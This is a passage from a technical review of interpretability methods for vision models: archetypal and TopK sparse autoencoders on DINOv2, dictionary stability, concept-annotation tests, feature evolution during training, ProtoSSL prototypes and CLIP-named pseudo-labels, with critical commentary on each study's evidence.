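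The weights in a group add up to 1, so a patch can reach the rabbit archetype but cannot go past it. A concept is then a region around an archetype. The idea draws on transformers, in which each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the network adds the heads' outputs.

This proposal is closer to clustering than the dictionary is, since a k-means cluster is also a convex region, meaning that a straight line between two points in it never leaves it. But a centroid is the average of a cluster's members, whereas an archetype is an extreme case that few images may resemble. K-means also assigns a single cluster number to the whole sum. Thirty archetypes in three groups of ten allow 1,000 combinations of one from each group, and k-means could need a cluster for each combination. If the proposal is correct, many clusters should be combinations of attributes, as the French horn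 clusters were.

Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training encourages this geometry because the network learns to match probabilities over two sets of 128,000 prototypes, which they call implicit clustering. The argument has a gap. Several layers separate the features from the prototypes, so the two are in different spaces, and a mixture of prototypes after those layers need not be a mixture of archetypes before them. Many image-level prototypes are probably also near-copies of one another.

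The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary. In one test, mixtures of only ten archetypes per image reproduced the features more accurately than the sparse autoencoder did. But the method fitted new archetypes to each image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images, which gave the archetypes an advantage.

They also prove that the groups cannot be identified from the features alone, because different sets of shapes can have the same sum. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. To recover the groups, researchers would need information from earlier layers, such as the attention weights.

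### A different dictionary on every run

K-means can give different clusters when its starting points change, and standard sparse autoencoders can likewise learn different dictionaries when the random seed changes. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same features four times, changing only the seed. They matched the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2 features scored 0.54.

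They suggest reading a score of about 0.5 to mean that half the entries survive and half are new. The same average could arise if every entry had only a moderate match, which would be worse because no entry would be reliable. In one of their examples, the second most important entry for "rabbit" in one run had a closest match of only 0.58 in another.

Their remedy restricts where entries can lie. Each one must be a weighted average of real features, so it cannot point in a direction where there are no images. Averaging over hundreds of millions of patches would be too slow, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 k-means centroids, collected in a matrix $C$. The dictionary is

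$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ allows small deviations. This raised stability to 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variation in the features, almost the same as the 89.5% of the TopK version. *Into the Rabbit Hull* uses a dictionary of this kind, built from 128,000 centroids, so k-means has a part even in this alternative to clusters.

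Some of the stability may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, every dictionary entry starts at one of the centroids instead of at a random point, so two runs that share their centroids start with the same dictionary. Repeating k-means with a new seed for each run would make the test stricter.

A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects, such as gems, and checked whether each kind of object got its own entry. With DINOv2's features, k-means scored 77%, the TopK autoencoder 81% and the archetypal autoencoder 95%. The collages came from sets of 9 to 20 kinds of object. If each kind appears equally often, always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 kinds and 80% with 20, so k-means may do little better than that. This is expected, because k-means must put all four objects in a collage into one group.

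The archetypal dictionary also has very specific entries, including one that fires on barbers but not their customers and another that fires on the shadows of dogs.

### Testing entries against human concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared entries with labels that people had given to photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They counted an entry as present in an image if its score was above zero, and measured its match with a label by

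$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{images with both}}{\text{images with the label} + \text{images with the entry}}.$$

If 100 photographs show a spotted breast and an entry fires on 80 photographs, 60 of them correctly, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. Up to three entries could also represent a label together, with the label counted as present if any of them fired. If a second entry fires on 30 other photographs, 25 of them correctly, the combined score rises to 170/210, or 0.81.

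This helps when several entries each cover some of the cases, but not with Klotz and colleagues' example of a "striped belly", which is divided between an entry for stripes and one for bellies. Accepting either entry would also pick out plain bellies and striped wings. The label requires both entries at once, which the method cannot express.

An entry could also match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labeled property, so they used an image generator to change one property at a time. For instance, it changed a bird's breast pattern from solid to spotted, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. If a match is correct, entries matched to the added property should start firing, and those matched to the removed property should stop.

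Trained autoencoders did clearly better than untrained ones on both tests. An existing measure, based on how similar an entry's images are to each other, gave the two almost the same scores. However, every autoencoder matched the labels much less well than linear probes did, which means much of the information in the features had no readable entry.

Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. With TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's features of birds, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 entries, but the response to edited images peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 entries and described whole images, so the advice may not apply to a dictionary of 32,000 entries that describes image patches.

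Chiaburu and colleagues tested entries without human labels, using the earlier method in which a language model explains an entry and then predicts its activation. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations, as a range over three datasets. The matching pursuit version chooses entries one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left over.

| Autoencoder | Share of entries active | DINOv2 | Standard vision transformer | SigLIP |
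|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 50% | 0.20–0.35 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.25–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.06–0.16 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35–0.43 | 0.28–0.42 | 0.28–0.32 |

All of these autoencoders accounted for at least 89% of the variation in the features, so good reconstruction does not make dictionary entries easy to explain. The first two are hardly sparse, though. A patch that activates a fifth of the dictionary is very different from one that activates eight entries out of 32,000, so the low TopK scores may not carry over to sparser dictionaries.

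The test itself probably lowers the scores too, because the language model works from captions of 16 large squares, and these can easily miss a texture. In a survey of 16 people, the model's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This is encouraging, but the survey covered only two entries, "branches" and "water". Chiaburu and colleagues also found that their score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of interpretability, so a dictionary that does well on one measure may do poorly on another.

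### Following entries through training

All these tests examine finished networks. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, tried to follow entries as they develop. They trained a small vision transformer for 300 epochs and fitted autoencoders to its layers at many points during training. To match an entry to one at another layer or epoch, they ranked images by how strongly each one activated the entry and looked for an entry there with a similar ranking. They also applied the original autoencoder to the features from that layer or epoch, and kept whichever match was better.

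Entries that moved usually moved towards earlier layers, mostly in the first part of training. Deeper layers settled sooner. The share of entries specific to one class rose from 8% (70 of 825) after the first epoch to 33% (461 of 1,406) at the end.

Two autoencoders fitted to identical features can learn different dictionaries, which is a problem for this method. An entry may seem to vanish between epochs because the second autoencoder did not learn it. Reusing the original autoencoder helps only if the network still represents the property in the same direction. Fitting two autoencoders to features from the same epoch would show how many matches fail even when the network has not changed.

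The study provides little evidence about how a training task shapes features, because it trained the network only on ImageNet labels. One would expect growth in class-specific entries when training a network to predict classes. Järve and colleagues leave self-supervised training to future work.

Researchers could apply this method to DeepCluster by counting the entries specific to one pseudo-label and checking whether they fade when k-means regroups the images. Entries that survive many regroupings would be good candidates for what the task as a whole teaches. Running the same analysis on rotation prediction would help separate the effects of clustering from those of training in general.

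Another way to study what a pretext task teaches is to compare trained networks. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from captions) and a transformer trained on labels. The encoder for one network has to produce scores from which the decoders can reconstruct the features of all three. The networks shared many entries, which tended to be the important ones, but DINOv2 also had some of its own. Those entries may not come from self-supervision, because the networks differ in their training images as well as their tasks. The DINO and CLIP networks that Liu and colleagues trained on the same images would make a cleaner comparison.

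### Prototypes tied to real examples

Sparse autoencoders explain features after training, whereas *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) builds readable units into the model. It works with electrocardiograms and sound rather than photographs, but its method starts from prototypes much like SwAV's.

The network first learns 1,000 prototypes without labels. It describes each recording by its similarity to every prototype, and contrastive training makes these descriptions alike for two recordings of the same patient. A penalty keeps the prototypes apart. Using a labelled dataset, the program then scores each prototype for each diagnosis by how much more strongly it responds to recordings with that diagnosis than to those without it. It gives every diagnosis 14 prototypes, choosing the assignment with the highest total score. Finally, it replaces each prototype with the features of the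 most similar real recording with that diagnosis, or part of such a recording.

The last step distinguishes these prototypes from cluster centres. The images nearest to a SwAV prototype only approximate it, whereas in ProtoSSL the example shown is the one the model compares with new recordings.

Seven final-year medical students judged the prototypes without knowing which model had produced them. They accepted 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of those trained directly on labels. The label-trained model was slightly more accurate on that dataset. Song and colleagues conclude that learning patterns before labels gives more representative examples. But ProtoSSL, unlike the label-trained model, had also trained on a separate, large collection of recordings, which could explain part of the difference.

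The study also tested only four of the dataset's 71 diagnoses. The program assigned 14 prototypes to each diagnosis, which used 994 of the 1,000 available, so it had to name nearly every prototype, even if it fitted no diagnosis well. The students' ratings show that the chosen recordings are good examples of four diagnoses, but they don't show what the prototypes represented before the program named them.

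### Names supplied in advance

A more direct approach is to name the clusters before the network trains on them. Luo, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks*, did this for photographs of people. K-means divides the features of a trained DINO network into the background and two to four regions of the body. CLIP compares each region with a fixed list of words, such as "hair" or "shoes", and the best match becomes the region's pseudo-label. CLIP also labels the whole person with attributes such as gender and hairstyle. DINO then continues training and also learns to predict these labels.

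The experiments separate the effect of the clusters from the effect of the names. The table gives scores out of 100 for recognising the same person in different photographs, predicting attributes, and marking body parts.

| Added to DINO's training | Same person | Attributes | Body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.7 | 82.8 | 55.1 |
| Regions without names | 61.5 | 82.7 | 55.5 |
| Regions with names | 61.2 | 82.5 | 55.8 |
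| Attributes with names | 61.0 | 83.4 | 55.0 |
| Both kinds of name | 60.5 | 82.9 | 55.3 |
| Both, with specialised subnetworks | 63.6 | 84.9 | 57.0 |

Naming the regions raised the score for body parts by 0.3 points and lowered the score for recognising people by 0.3, differences so small that they could be due to chance. Most of the loss in recognising people had already appeared when the network trained on unnamed regions.

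Adding attribute names lowered performance by 1.7 points. This fits the argument of Bizeul and colleagues that cross-entropy pulls together the features of images with the same label. Two women in trousers and long sleeves share many attributes, but a system that searches for one of them needs the details that the labels omit. Adding specialised subnetworks, which let the model produce different features for different tasks, raised performance by more than the 1.7 points lost. Testing plain DINO with the same subnetworks would show how much of the improvement comes from the names and how much from the larger network.

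As with rotation prediction, the network can still use shortcuts when the targets are named. Shoes are usually at the bottom of a photograph and hair at the top, so the network could rely on position. The network also trains on CLIP's labeling mistakes. When Luo and colleagues compared CLIP's attribute labels with human ones, 84.2% were correct.

A fixed list also prevents unexpected findings such as the cluster of felt-like images. Luo and colleagues' method always gives a region the nearest word, even if no word fits. Since k-means finds the regions before CLIP names them, a region with no good match could keep its number instead. CLIP's confidence was 0.5 or lower for just under a fifth of the regions, and those would be the first to check for anything missing from the list.
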